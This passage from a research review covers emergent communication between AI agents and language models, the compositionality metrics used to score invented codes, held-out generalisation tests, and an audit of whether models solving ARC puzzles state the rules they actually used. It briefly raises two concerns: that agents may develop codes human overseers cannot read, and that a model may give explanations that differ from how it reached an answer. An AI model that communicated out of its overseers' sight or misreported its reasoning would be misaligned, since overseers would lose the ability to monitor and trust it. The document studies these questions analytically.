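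Carmeli and colleagues anticipated one form of prior knowledge. A sender that recognises the French flag can write "France", so they also had a language model generate flags that do not exist. The models cannot use country names for these flags, but they already have words for stripes, stars and colours and can already combine them.

Pixtral scored between 4 and 17 per cent, roughly chance, when it played with a copy of itself in ordinary language, but 71 per cent on photographs when the two copies used secret languages they had made up separately. This difference is hard to explain, and until someone does, Pixtral's results are weak evidence about communication in either condition.

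### Attempts to keep prior knowledge out

Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization in a Referential Game*, addressed the problem of identical players by pairing models from different companies, GLM-5 as sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver. They also replaced pictures with meaningless strings. In the easier of two games, each object was a string of four letters from an eight-letter alphabet, and the sender described it with 12 symbols from a separate two-symbol alphabet. The receiver chose among eight candidates. The models kept fixed weights, and an optimiser rewrote their instructions according to how well they played.

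Even here, a receiver can beat chance by relying on an assumption about the code, such as that each letter has its own block of symbols. Under that assumption, a message with two identical blocks must describe an object with a repeated letter, so the receiver can rule out every candidate with a different pattern of repeats without having learned what any block means. Anand and colleagues simulated this strategy, which won 58.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 12.5 per cent for chance.

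The pattern of repeats acts like a hash with 15 possible values, one for each way four letters can repeat. Adding up the frequencies of these patterns gives 58.8 per cent, almost exactly the simulated figure. A score of 55 per cent would therefore look impressive next to chance but require no vocabulary. For this reason, Anand and colleagues used the simulated score as their baseline. Their optimised players beat that baseline on objects the players had never seen.

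In the harder game, the message was one symbol too short to give each letter its own block. In some runs, the players solved this by reading an object's three letters as a number in base 6 and sending it in binary. This code is systematic and works for new objects, but the models already knew about number bases, as did the human pair that rediscovered base 3 in *Math Takes Two*. The players also needed the researchers to penalise the sender for using one message for several objects and to optimise the sender before the receiver.

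Agreement between the players could also come from the model that rewrote their instructions. Although the two players have different weights, by default Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions of both. It did so separately and never saw both sides of a game, but it could still tend to propose the same code to each.

In early experiments for *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) wanted one model to describe a patient's symptoms and another to look up the treatment. But the models relied on what they already knew about medicine, so the first had less need of the second. The researchers replaced the patient with a cube-shaped alien called the Veyru, whose treatments no model could already know.

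Each character in a message used up one second of treatment time. The models wrote English when they had 2,000 seconds per round. When they had 150 seconds and could discuss each round afterwards, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models developed much shorter codes. In one message, "@L12gA", GPT-5.4 instructed its partner to sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The models could also produce and understand some new combinations that followed the rules of their code, so at least some of the codes were compositional.

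But the models did not have to invent that structure, because the treatments came from templates with slots for the face, the intensity and the duration, and the English descriptions already had separate words for these. In "@L12gA", L is the first letter of "left", g is the first letter of "gentle", and 12 is the number itself. The discussions between rounds had no length limit, so the models could define their codes in plain English. Without these discussions, new codes did not develop. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured how far the messages had moved from English by how badly an English language model predicted them. That measure captures unusual spelling, but a code that abbreviates English word by word would also score as very far from English.

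*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes another way to limit borrowing. People and language models first learned an artificial language in which each combination of shape, colour and amount had its own word, such as "watopo", with no meaningful parts. They then used the language in a discrimination game and finally had to name 27 combinations, 12 of which were new to them. Since the starting language has no structure to copy, any structure in the later words must have arisen during learning and play. However, the players, human or artificial, may still favour separate parts for shape and colour because every language they know has them.

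### When prior knowledge is part of the ability

Many people would object that this standard is unreasonable. Everyone uses prior knowledge to solve problems, and a person who uses school arithmetic in *Math Takes Two* isn't cheating. ARC-AGI itself assumes prior knowledge and publishes training tasks to teach it. Comparative psychologists face the same issue with animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts animal experiments for AI agents, explains that these psychologists interpret a result in light of the animal's evolution, earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus. The corresponding practice in AI is to compare packages, each consisting of a learning algorithm and its training curriculum.

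This objection is right about many claims. If a company wants to know whether two models can coordinate a repair over a slow connection, it doesn't matter whether their code comes from English, as long as the real work resembles the test. The objection also applies to the worry, raised by Carmeli et al. and Stengel-Eskin et al., that people will be unable to monitor AI agents. A code that human overseers cannot read is a problem wherever its structure came from.

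Prior knowledge matters more when a score is supposed to show how well a system copes with something new. Practice on a million similar puzzles then substitutes for that ability, and it can leave the system poorly prepared for a different kind of puzzle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect central to an unfamiliar game but kept considering known games such as Tetris and Pong instead of acting on it.

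The claim that a need to communicate leads agents to develop a compositional code is the most vulnerable to pretraining, because a pretrained model already has a compositional language. Experiments with such models can show which pressures make them shorten or reorganise a language, and how well other models learn the result. To test whether a need to communicate can produce compositional structure, researchers still need agents that start without a language, or at least a comparison that shows how much of the structure came from pretraining.

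## What compositionality scores and held-out combinations can detect

High accuracy does not show whether messages have reusable parts, so researchers usually calculate a compositionality score from the messages or test the agents on combinations of attributes that never occurred together in training.

### Topographic similarity

The most popular score, according to *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024), is topographic similarity. It measures whether similar inputs get similar messages:

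1. For every pair of inputs, count the attributes in which they differ.
2. For the two messages, find the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one message into the other.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank.

An ordered code gives a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square the messages AA, AB, BA and BB, respectively. A scrambled code gives the same objects, in the same order, the messages AA, BB, AB and BA. The four objects make six pairs.

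| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, ordered code | Edit distance, scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the ordered code, the two lists of distances are identical, so the score is 1. For the scrambled code, both lists have a mean of 4/3. The products of the deviations from the mean sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations sum to 4/3 in each list, so the correlation is −0.5. Both codes give every object its own message, and agents using either one win every round.

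With only four objects, a perfect score can easily be luck. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. Eight of them score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, so agents that assigned messages at random would look perfectly compositional a third of the time. With hundreds of objects, this risk is negligible.

### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced two scores that look for more specific kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, checks whether each position in the message is about a single attribute. For position j, the score is

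[I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j)

Here I is mutual information, H is entropy and s_j is the symbol in position j. That symbol is most informative about attribute a₁ and second most informative about a₂. A position scores 1 if its symbol depends on only one attribute, and 0 if it is equally informative about a₁ and a₂. Posdis is the average over all positions.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, uses the same formula but replaces the symbol in a position with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message. This suits languages in which order doesn't matter, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

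The table adds a third code to the two above. This code uses a separate letter for each attribute value (A for red, B for blue, C for circle, D for square) but puts the colour letter first for circles and second for squares.

| | Ordered code | Scrambled code | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | AA | AA | AC |
| red square | AB | BB | DA |
| blue circle | BA | AB | BC |
| blue square | BB | BA | DB |
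| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Posdis | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Bosdis | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The ordered code gets the lowest possible bosdis because it reuses its letters. An A means red in the first position and circle in the second, so the number of As is equally informative about colour and shape. The scrambled code scores above zero on posdis because its first letter names the shape, although its second letter means nothing by itself.

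In the free-order code, each letter always has the same meaning, yet the code scores only 0.5 on topographic similarity. *Shaping Shared Languages* warns of this problem and a similar one with synonyms, so it measures both separately. Posdis does even worse here because it assumes a fixed order, as *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) points out.

The scores also disagree about codes that agents develop themselves. Across all of Chaabouni and colleagues' successful runs, the correlation between topographic similarity and posdis was only 0.08. All three scores are based on the assumption that a complex meaning is just a set of simpler ones. Human languages have words, such as "not", that do more than add a meaning to a set, and these scores cannot detect them.

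### Matching words to concepts

*Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) presents a method that produces a dictionary as well as a score, because a score of 0.4 alone does not show what the words mean. The method counts how often each of the agents' words occurs in messages about each human concept, such as "red" or "triangle". It then pairs words with concepts one to one so that the total count is as high as possible. The score is this total divided by the number of words or concepts, whichever is larger for each message. It is 1 if every word stands for exactly one concept.

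In the game, the sender describes everything that fits a phrase, such as all red triangles. The table shows results for synthetic objects with five attributes of ten values each, which makes 50 concepts. The two channels are different techniques for training networks to send discrete symbols.

| Channel | Concepts per phrase | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Concept-best-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
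| Gumbel-softmax | 1 | 86% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Quantised | 1 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 4 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Quantised | 4 | 77% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The code with the lowest topographic similarity has by far the best match between words and concepts, at 0.73. This must be partly because its messages are single words, so any two different messages are exactly one edit apart and the distances contain almost no information. One-word messages also have no parts to combine, so the 0.73 shows a good vocabulary rather than a compositional code. When the phrases combined four concepts, the match fell to 0.23, although the agents were still 77 per cent accurate.

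The dictionary also helps explain poor scores. In the first row, the agents used only 18 words for 50 concepts, so more than half of the concepts had no word.

Concept-best-matching ignores position, so it can match the two letters of the ordered code (AA, AB, BA, BB) to at most two of the four concepts, and this perfectly compositional code scores below 1. Because the algorithm always chooses the best available pairs, even random messages score above zero, so researchers need a comparison with shuffled messages to interpret a low score. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only on data already labelled with the right phrases.

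### Similar messages for similar pixels

Topographic similarity depends on how researchers measure the distance between inputs. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes two common choices for pictures. Researchers can count the attributes that differ or compare the features that the agents' own image encoder extracts. If they compare image features, agents can get a high score without naming any attribute.

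Suppose the sender sorts photographs into four levels of brightness and sends AAA, AAB, ABB or BBB. The edit distance between two messages equals the number of levels between the photographs. If the researcher also measures the distance between photographs in levels of brightness, the topographic similarity is 1, even though a black cat and a black car get the same message. Real encoders produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a sender can round those into a few levels in the same way.

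*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) explains why topographic similarity is still a reasonable rule of thumb. A simple function connecting messages with meanings tends to preserve distances. But a function that rounds pixel values is also simple, so preserved distances do not show what the messages are about.

Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, found signs of this in trained agents. Their pictures contained up to five characters, and each of the two distractors changed at least one spatial relation between the characters. The agents chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and similarity scores based on their internal representations were all positive. Yet classifiers trained on the messages could not identify the characters in the picture. Keresztury and Bruni concluded that the agents were communicating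 about lower-level properties.

This conclusion goes a little too far. The candidates differed in how the characters were arranged, so the agents might have described the layout without naming each character. The classifier may also have failed because it was weak. But the experiment does show that positive similarity scores and high accuracy can occur together even when no one can identify the objects from the messages.

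Counting attributes avoids the problem with pixels but makes the score depend on the researcher's list. A code in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) illustrates this dependence. The input is a pair of numbers, each with 31 possible values, and the sender transmits their difference and their sum, both modulo 31. For the input (5, 3) it sends "2 8".

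Neither symbol alone gives any information about either number, so posdis is 0. If the researcher had listed the difference and the sum as the attributes, the same messages would have scored 1. A high score therefore means that the messages follow the attributes the researcher listed, or something closely correlated with them, while a low score may only mean that the agents use different attributes. Nobody has a complete list of attributes for ordinary photographs.

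### Held-out combinations and how they leak

Agents that have only memorised a label for each training object fail a held-out combination test when they first meet a new combination, such as a blue square. The test doesn't require a theory of what the messages should look like.

Agents that send a hash of the pixels can still pass a test on held-out combinations in a discrimination game, so the test is more informative when the receiver has to reconstruct the input or sees a different picture of the target. The test also covers only new combinations of known concepts. *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) keeps every test phrase out of training but does not hold out single concepts, because agents that know "red" and "triangle" cannot work out "square" from them.

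The choice of held-out items can create less obvious shortcuts. In 2023, Bernard and Mickus created pictures of objects with five features that had two options each: shape (cube or sphere), size, colour (red or blue), vertical position and horizontal position. From the 32 possible categories, they chose training categories so that no two differed in only one feature. Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, point out that agents could therefore ignore one of the features and still perform perfectly in training, and that to some extent they did.

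Suppose the agents never mention size. Two training categories would then get the same message only if they differed only in size, and the training set contains no such pair.

Testing on the held-out categories would hardly reveal that the agents have no word for size. If the distractor is equally likely to come from any of the other 31 categories, only one differs from the target in size alone, and in that case the receiver has to guess and is right half the time. Agents that otherwise communicate perfectly would therefore win 61 of 62 rounds, or 98.4 per cent.

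For the 2024 experiments, Bernard and colleagues changed the split to hold out one category and every category that differs from it in exactly three features. This rule gives 11 held-out categories, although the paper counts 10. Some training categories now differ in only one feature, so agents that ignore a feature lose a few training games. The 21 training categories form 210 possible pairs, and only five of them differ in, say, shape alone. If all pairs are equally common, agents that ignore shape lose about one training game in 84.

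This may help explain why classifiers could read every feature except shape perfectly from the messages in the version of the game with the clearest training signal, in which the agents saw different pictures of the same category. The classifiers got shape right only 64.2 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Another possible reason is that these networks have more trouble telling cubes from spheres. Topographic similarity was 0.39, although the agents communicated about categories very reliably.

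Agents can also score well on held-out combinations because the training data cover most of the space. Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on 90 per cent of a sample of 10,000 combinations of two attributes and tested them on the other 10 per cent. With 100 values per attribute, the sample included every possible combination, and the agents got 92.7 per cent of the unseen ones right. With 140 values, the sample covered about half of the space, and accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent. With 200 values, it covered a quarter, and accuracy was 22.8 per cent.

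All three cases used the same amount of training data. In the first case, the agents had seen each value with about 90 of its 100 possible partners, so good performance on the held-out combinations is much weaker evidence of reusable parts than you would expect from the phrase "unseen combinations".

Failure on held-out combinations is ambiguous as well. Keresztury and Bruni tested agents on questions about pairs of characters that had not occurred together in training, and the agents did badly. A single network that answered the questions without any communication did somewhat better but still badly, so at least part of the agents' failure had nothing to do with their code.

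### Does generalisation require a compositional code?

Testing agents on held-out combinations would be a good substitute for compositionality scores if non-compositional codes could not pass the test. Researchers disagree about whether they can, and Ben Zion and colleagues cite three papers on each side. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) had already listed three studies in which agents generalised without even weak forms of compositionality.

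The most thorough of these is by Chaabouni and colleagues. In their reconstruction game, agents trained on 90 per cent of all combinations and were tested on the rest. The agents handled the unseen combinations almost perfectly when there were many possible inputs, but got none of them right when inputs had two attributes of ten values each.

The researchers then checked, in each of 141 settings, whether agents with more compositional codes generalised better. The settings differed in the number of attributes and values, message length and vocabulary size. Only four had a significant correlation (p < 0.01) between generalisation and at least one of the three scores. Chance alone would produce about that many, since 141 × (1 − 0.99³) is 4.2 if the tests are independent.

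But most settings had at most ten runs. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to be almost 0.8 to be significant at this level, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Codes that generalise well can have very different compositionality scores. In a setting with two attributes of 100 values and messages of three symbols, codes with a test accuracy above 98 per cent had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. One code got more than 99 per cent of unseen combinations right, but its posdis was only 0.05 because each of its three positions carried similar amounts of information about both attributes.

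Compositionality did seem sufficient for generalisation. Of the codes with a posdis above 0.5, 90 per cent achieved a test accuracy above 80 per cent. The same was true of only 50 per cent of codes with a bosdis above 0.5, and 11 per cent of those with a topographic similarity above 0.5. These shares combine very different settings, including small ones in which hardly any agents generalise, so the 11 per cent may reflect the settings more than the score. Even so, a high topographic similarity did not guarantee generalisation.

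Kharitonov and Baroni argued that compositionality is useful only in relation to a task. They wrote the sender's messages by hand, trained only the receiver, and held out a random fifth of the data for testing. One sender transmitted the two numbers directly, and the other transmitted their difference and sum. The table shows the test accuracy of one type of receiver, averaged over 20 runs.

| What the receiver must output | Messages give the two numbers | Messages give difference and sum |
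|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | 97% | 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Another arithmetic mixture of the two | 0% | 0% |

Each of the two codes helps only when its symbols correspond directly to the required output. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly for properties such as generalisation and fast learning.

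Auersperger and Pecina replied in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*. They accept that a compositional code is not special when considered apart from its task, but argue that in the real world the same factors recur in many situations and matter for many tasks. They note that languages have a word for water rather than a word for "water and the wind ...". A separate symbol for each factor can therefore be reused across tasks, a benefit that an experiment with a single arbitrary task cannot show.

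Auersperger and Pecina object mainly to the test data used by Chaabouni and colleagues. A random 10 per cent of combinations contains only values that the agents have already seen paired with many other values. Auersperger and Pecina therefore made one value rare. They again used two attributes with 100 values each, numbered from 0 to 99, but included the value 0 in only three training combinations: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other 196 combinations containing 0 formed an out-of-distribution test set.

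They first trained each agent alone with hand-written compositional messages. The receiver design Chaabouni and colleagues had used got only 44 per cent of the rare combinations right, even though every message was perfect. An attention-based receiver got nearly all of them right. So a compositional code is of limited use to a receiver that doesn't learn to read it compositionally.

In the full game, both agents had to develop the code themselves. Each design had 20 runs.

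| Design of both agents | Common values, new combinations | Rare value, new combinations | Posdis | Bosdis | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | 91% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Auersperger and Pecina | 98% | 42% | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

Runs varied widely around the average of 42 per cent, with some pairs getting almost everything right, some about half and some nothing. The pairs that got about half right had usually learned to communicate the rare value in one position of the input but replaced it with another value in the other position. No pair with low scores on both posdis and topographic similarity generalised well, but many pairs with high scores still failed. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had found.

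They calculated the compositionality scores from messages about the rare-value inputs, a weakness that the paper does not discuss. A sender with no stable symbol for 0 will produce inconsistent messages for those inputs, which lowers both the score and the accuracy. Some of the relationship between the two therefore comes from how they calculated the scores. Chaabouni and colleagues calculated their scores on the training data, so the two studies are not directly comparable. The result also depends on the choice of score, since the design that failed completely had a much higher bosdis than the other.

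The two results can both be right. As the code with a posdis of 0.05 shows, agents do not need a compositional code to fill small gaps in an almost complete table. But they probably need something like a separate symbol for a value they have seen with only two or three partners. The falling accuracy in the experiment with 100, 140 and 200 values suggests the same, because agents with independent symbols for every value would have coped much better with sparse data.

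A random split of the combinations is a poor test of compositionality. A split that makes some values rare is more demanding, but a low score may reflect how slowly neural networks learn from a few examples. Auersperger and Pecina raise this objection themselves and reply that people can learn from so little data.

### High held-out accuracy with mostly holistic codes

The two kinds of evidence can diverge widely, as a recent experiment with video shows. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) had agents watch simulated balls slide down a ramp and bounce. The agents had to communicate about elasticity and friction, which can't be seen in a single picture. A receiver used the messages about two balls to judge which was more elastic and which had more friction.

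Each property had five levels, which makes a grid of 25 combinations. Kaszyński held out five of them, one from every row and every column, so the agents saw each level of elasticity with four of the five levels of friction. He counted a code as compositional if its posdis was above 0.4, because the runs fell into two groups on either side of that value.

| Senders | Symbols in total | Both comparisons right, held-out combinations | Runs with a compositional code |
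|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 | 76.7% | 43 of 80 |
| One, as a control | 4 | 87.1% | 7 of 20 |
| Four | 8 | 98.3% | 80 of 80 |

The control scored about ten percentage points higher than the standard pair on held-out combinations, although fewer of its runs produced a compositional code. Thirteen of its 20 runs counted as holistic. Ranking the two designs by held-out accuracy would therefore have wrongly identified the control as more compositional.

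The paper is not entirely clear about the control, because the text describes a single sender with four symbols but the results table lists two agents. Kaszyński says that the control has the same capacity as four senders with two symbols each, and concludes that the number of agents matters rather than the amount they can send. But four such senders transmit eight symbols, as the paper confirms elsewhere. That allows 390,625 different messages, compared with 625 for four symbols. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that four senders did better partly because they could send more.

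Within the standard design, compositional codes did modestly better than holistic ones on held-out combinations, with 79.3 per cent accuracy compared with 75.9 per cent (p = 0.011). The correlation between posdis and held-out accuracy was 0.43, so posdis accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in that accuracy between runs.

Holistic codes probably do so well because the properties are continuous and the questions only ask which ball has more of each. Suppose a sender has no message for a held-out combination and instead uses the message for a neighbouring one in the grid, which has the right friction but an elasticity one step too high or too low. If the other ball's message is accurate, the error matters only when the other ball has that neighbouring elasticity. Leaving ties aside, this happens one time in four, and the receiver then guesses right half the time. The agents would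 therefore get both comparisons right 87.5 per cent of the time without being able to describe the new combination. This is close to the control's score, though nobody has checked whether the control's runs used such a code.

This experiment also computes posdis differently from Chaabouni and colleagues. Kaszyński divides by the information a position carries about its main attribute instead of by the position's entropy. A position that is mostly noise but carries a little information about elasticity, and none about friction, would score close to 1 by his formula and close to 0 by the original.

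The channel's design also helped the agents. In the standard design, each sender had two message positions with five symbols each, which matched the two properties with five levels each. But nobody told the agents what to put in the positions, and in 37 of 80 runs they did not encode the two properties separately.

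## Checking the rule behind a correct answer

Compositionality scores and held-out combinations give only indirect evidence of what agents have learned. If the solver is a language model, researchers can also ask it for the rule it used. Beger and colleagues did this with abstract grid puzzles in an audit first posted in October 2025 and since revised. They checked how often a right answer came with the rule the puzzle's designers intended.

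### Puzzles grouped by concept

A program can solve one ARC puzzle and still fail on others that involve the same idea. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) showed this with a program that had come second in an ARC contest. The program had solved a puzzle in which objects move to a boundary, but with three guesses at each, it solved only 8 per cent of new puzzles about boundaries. It solved 29 per cent of new puzzles about top and bottom.

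In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell grouped ARC-style puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles, which the designers tried to make easy for people, and each puzzle has three test grids. Beger and colleagues count each test grid as a separate task, which makes 480 tasks.

The audit covered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with ARC's usual digits standing for colours. For each task, a model had to return an output grid and a rule in English. In the main comparison, it could also run Python code. The human answers came from unpublished data from the 2023 study, whose participants saw images.

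The team read the rules and sorted them into three classes:

- A correct and intended rule expresses the designers' idea.
- A correct but unintended rule works on all the demonstrations but relies on something else.
- An incorrect rule fails on the demonstrations.

To find out how subjective this sorting is, four annotators independently classified 192 of the rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8 per cent of them, and Cohen's kappa was 0.70. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

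κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply that annotators assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. The classification is reliable enough to compare models, but the label of any single rule is debatable.

### Different rules for the same puzzle

In one puzzle about top and bottom, several shapes are arranged vertically, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. With text input, o3 proposed removing any object that touches the highest or lowest non-empty row, which the team accepted as the intended idea. With images, o3 again stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid.

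Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and by the number that encodes their colour. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so a rule that uses them can fit the demonstrations only by coincidence. Gemini's output grid was wrong, so in this case the score alone would have been enough to detect a problem.

In another puzzle, the solver has to extract a shape from a patterned background. Claude got the right grid with a rule about the second smallest value. With text input, o3 looked for the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, then cropped the grid around it. o3's rule works on all three demonstrations but would fail if the shape reached the top row.

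Some unintended rules are closer to the concept. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule works on the puzzle's demonstrations and all three test grids, so even a perfect score would not have exposed it. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical lines, o3's rule narrowed the answer to two possibilities but didn't determine which was right, so it would succeed about half the time.

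Intended and unintended rules are sometimes hard to tell apart. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell bordered an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the concept of containment. But being connected to the edge is also a reasonable definition of "outside", and a programmer who understood the puzzle might write the same test.

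### Results with text and images

The table shows the results with medium reasoning effort and Python. For models with text input, the third column combines the rates that Beger and colleagues give separately for right and wrong grids. The human figure in that column is a minimum, because the 2023 study kept no rules for wrong grids.

| Solver and input | Right grid | Intended rule | Right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
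|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39.4% |
| People, images | 73% | at least 54% | 7.3% |

With text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for more than a quarter of its correct grids. Its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, yet the two models gave the intended rule equally often. The marking scheme rejected some of Claude's correct grids for formatting errors such as extra brackets. Accepting these would raise Claude's accuracy from 55.0 to 59.2 per cent.

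With images, accuracy understates how often the models find the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0 per cent of tasks but produced the right grid on only 29.2 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or misplaced an object. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49 per cent of o3's answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) also argues that perception limits vision-language models on puzzles of this kind.

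The marking also contributes to the gap, because a rule in words can be a little vague and still count as intended, while one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong.

### Did the models use the rules they stated?

A model could find the answer one way and then make up a different explanation. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule described the grid the model produced. The rule matched the grid in 92 to 98 per cent of cases with text and 94 to 97 per cent with images.

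This check is least informative for correct answers, where it matters most. If the intended rule and a shortcut both produce the correct grid, the grid fits either explanation. A model might have used the intended rule but described it badly, or used a shortcut but described the intended rule.

Wrong grids are better evidence that o3 used the rules it stated. With text, 52 per cent of o3's wrong grids, or about 61 tasks, came with a rule that fitted all the demonstrations but was not the intended one. Since o3's rules nearly always matched its grids, most of these rules must have led to o3's wrong grid, which would be unlikely if o3 had not used them.

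Writing a rule as a program makes clear what the rule is, because anyone can run it. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) had the model DeepSeek V3.2 write its rules as Python code. In one puzzle, the solver has to draw a border of the right thickness around nested shapes. All five programs from one version of their system set the thickness to the larger of the width of a gap in the picture and the difference between two colour numbers, with a special case for single cells. Another program used the shape of the innermost region.

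| Example | Innermost region | Thickness from shape | Thickness from colour numbers | Correct thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 4 × 3 | 2 | max(2, 1) = 2 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 (special case) | 1 |
| Training 3 | 2 × 2 | 2 | max(1, 2) = 2 | 2 |
| Training 4 | 3 × 3 | 3 | max(2, 3) = 3 | 3 |
| Training 5 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 (special case) | 1 |
| Test | 4 × 4 | 4 | max(1, 5) = 5 | 4 |

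Both rules fit all five training examples. On the test grid, the rule based on colour numbers makes the border one cell too thick. If the two test colours had been four numbers apart instead of five, this rule would have given the right answer, and nobody could have told from the score that the rule was wrong.

The successful rule may not be the designers' rule either. It uses the side length for squares but the shorter side minus one for rectangles, and only one training example contains a rectangle.

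### Replacing digits with symbols

If the numbers that stand for colours are arbitrary, a solver that has understood a puzzle should do equally well with other labels. Beger and colleagues tested this on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by replacing each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. They gave both versions to GPT-5.2 with the same prompt and ran each twice.

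| Benchmark and run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the digits that represent colours. This fits with Gemini 3 having learned the ARC colour code. Replacing the digits with symbols also rules out shortcuts that depend on one colour having a larger number than another.

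But even a model never trained on ARC may find rows of punctuation harder to read than rows of digits. Shuffling the ten digits would be a useful control because it changes which digit stands for which colour but keeps the familiar format. A similar drop after shuffling would point to the colour code or to numerical coincidences, while no drop would suggest that the punctuation caused the original drop.

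GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and two-thirds on ARC-AGI-2 in this test, so most of its score on each benchmark did not depend on the digits. Beger and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers only one model.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

People saw coloured grids, so they couldn't use colour numbers. They might have found some of the same shortcuts if they had been given blocks of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but they reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on the text version show human-like abstraction. They say their results undermine that claim regardless of how people would do with digits.

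When o3 was given images, it still gave unintended or incorrect rules for 30 per cent of the grids it got right, so the text format probably doesn't explain the whole difference from people. This is only rough evidence, because o3 could use Python to turn the images back into numbers. Gemini and Claude each got only about 30 grids right with images, too few for a comparison.

Missing data are a more serious problem, because the team could not classify 19 per cent of the human rules for correct grids. Participants had given no rule or an unclear one. Leaving these cases out raises the human rate of unintended or incorrect rules from 7 to 9 per cent. If all the unclassified cases involved such rules, the rate would be 26 per cent, close to o3's 27. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be noticeably smaller than the reported 20 percentage points.

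The wording of the rules supports the view that people and models approach the puzzles differently. People more often used words such as "object" and "shape", while models more often wrote about cells, rows and pixels. However, the team chose these words after reading the rules, and a rule about cells can still describe an object.

Like other shortcuts, an unintended rule is not a mistake, because the demonstrations don't show which rule the designers intended. It matters when someone uses the score to predict how the solver will handle new cases of the same concept.

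A model doesn't always use the same rule for a given puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 tasks, using text without Python. The overall rates stayed stable, but the rule fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54 to 56 per cent of tasks. Some of this variation must come from the annotators. The audit therefore describes how often a model uses shortcuts but can't reliably predict whether it will use one on a given puzzle.

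### Newer models

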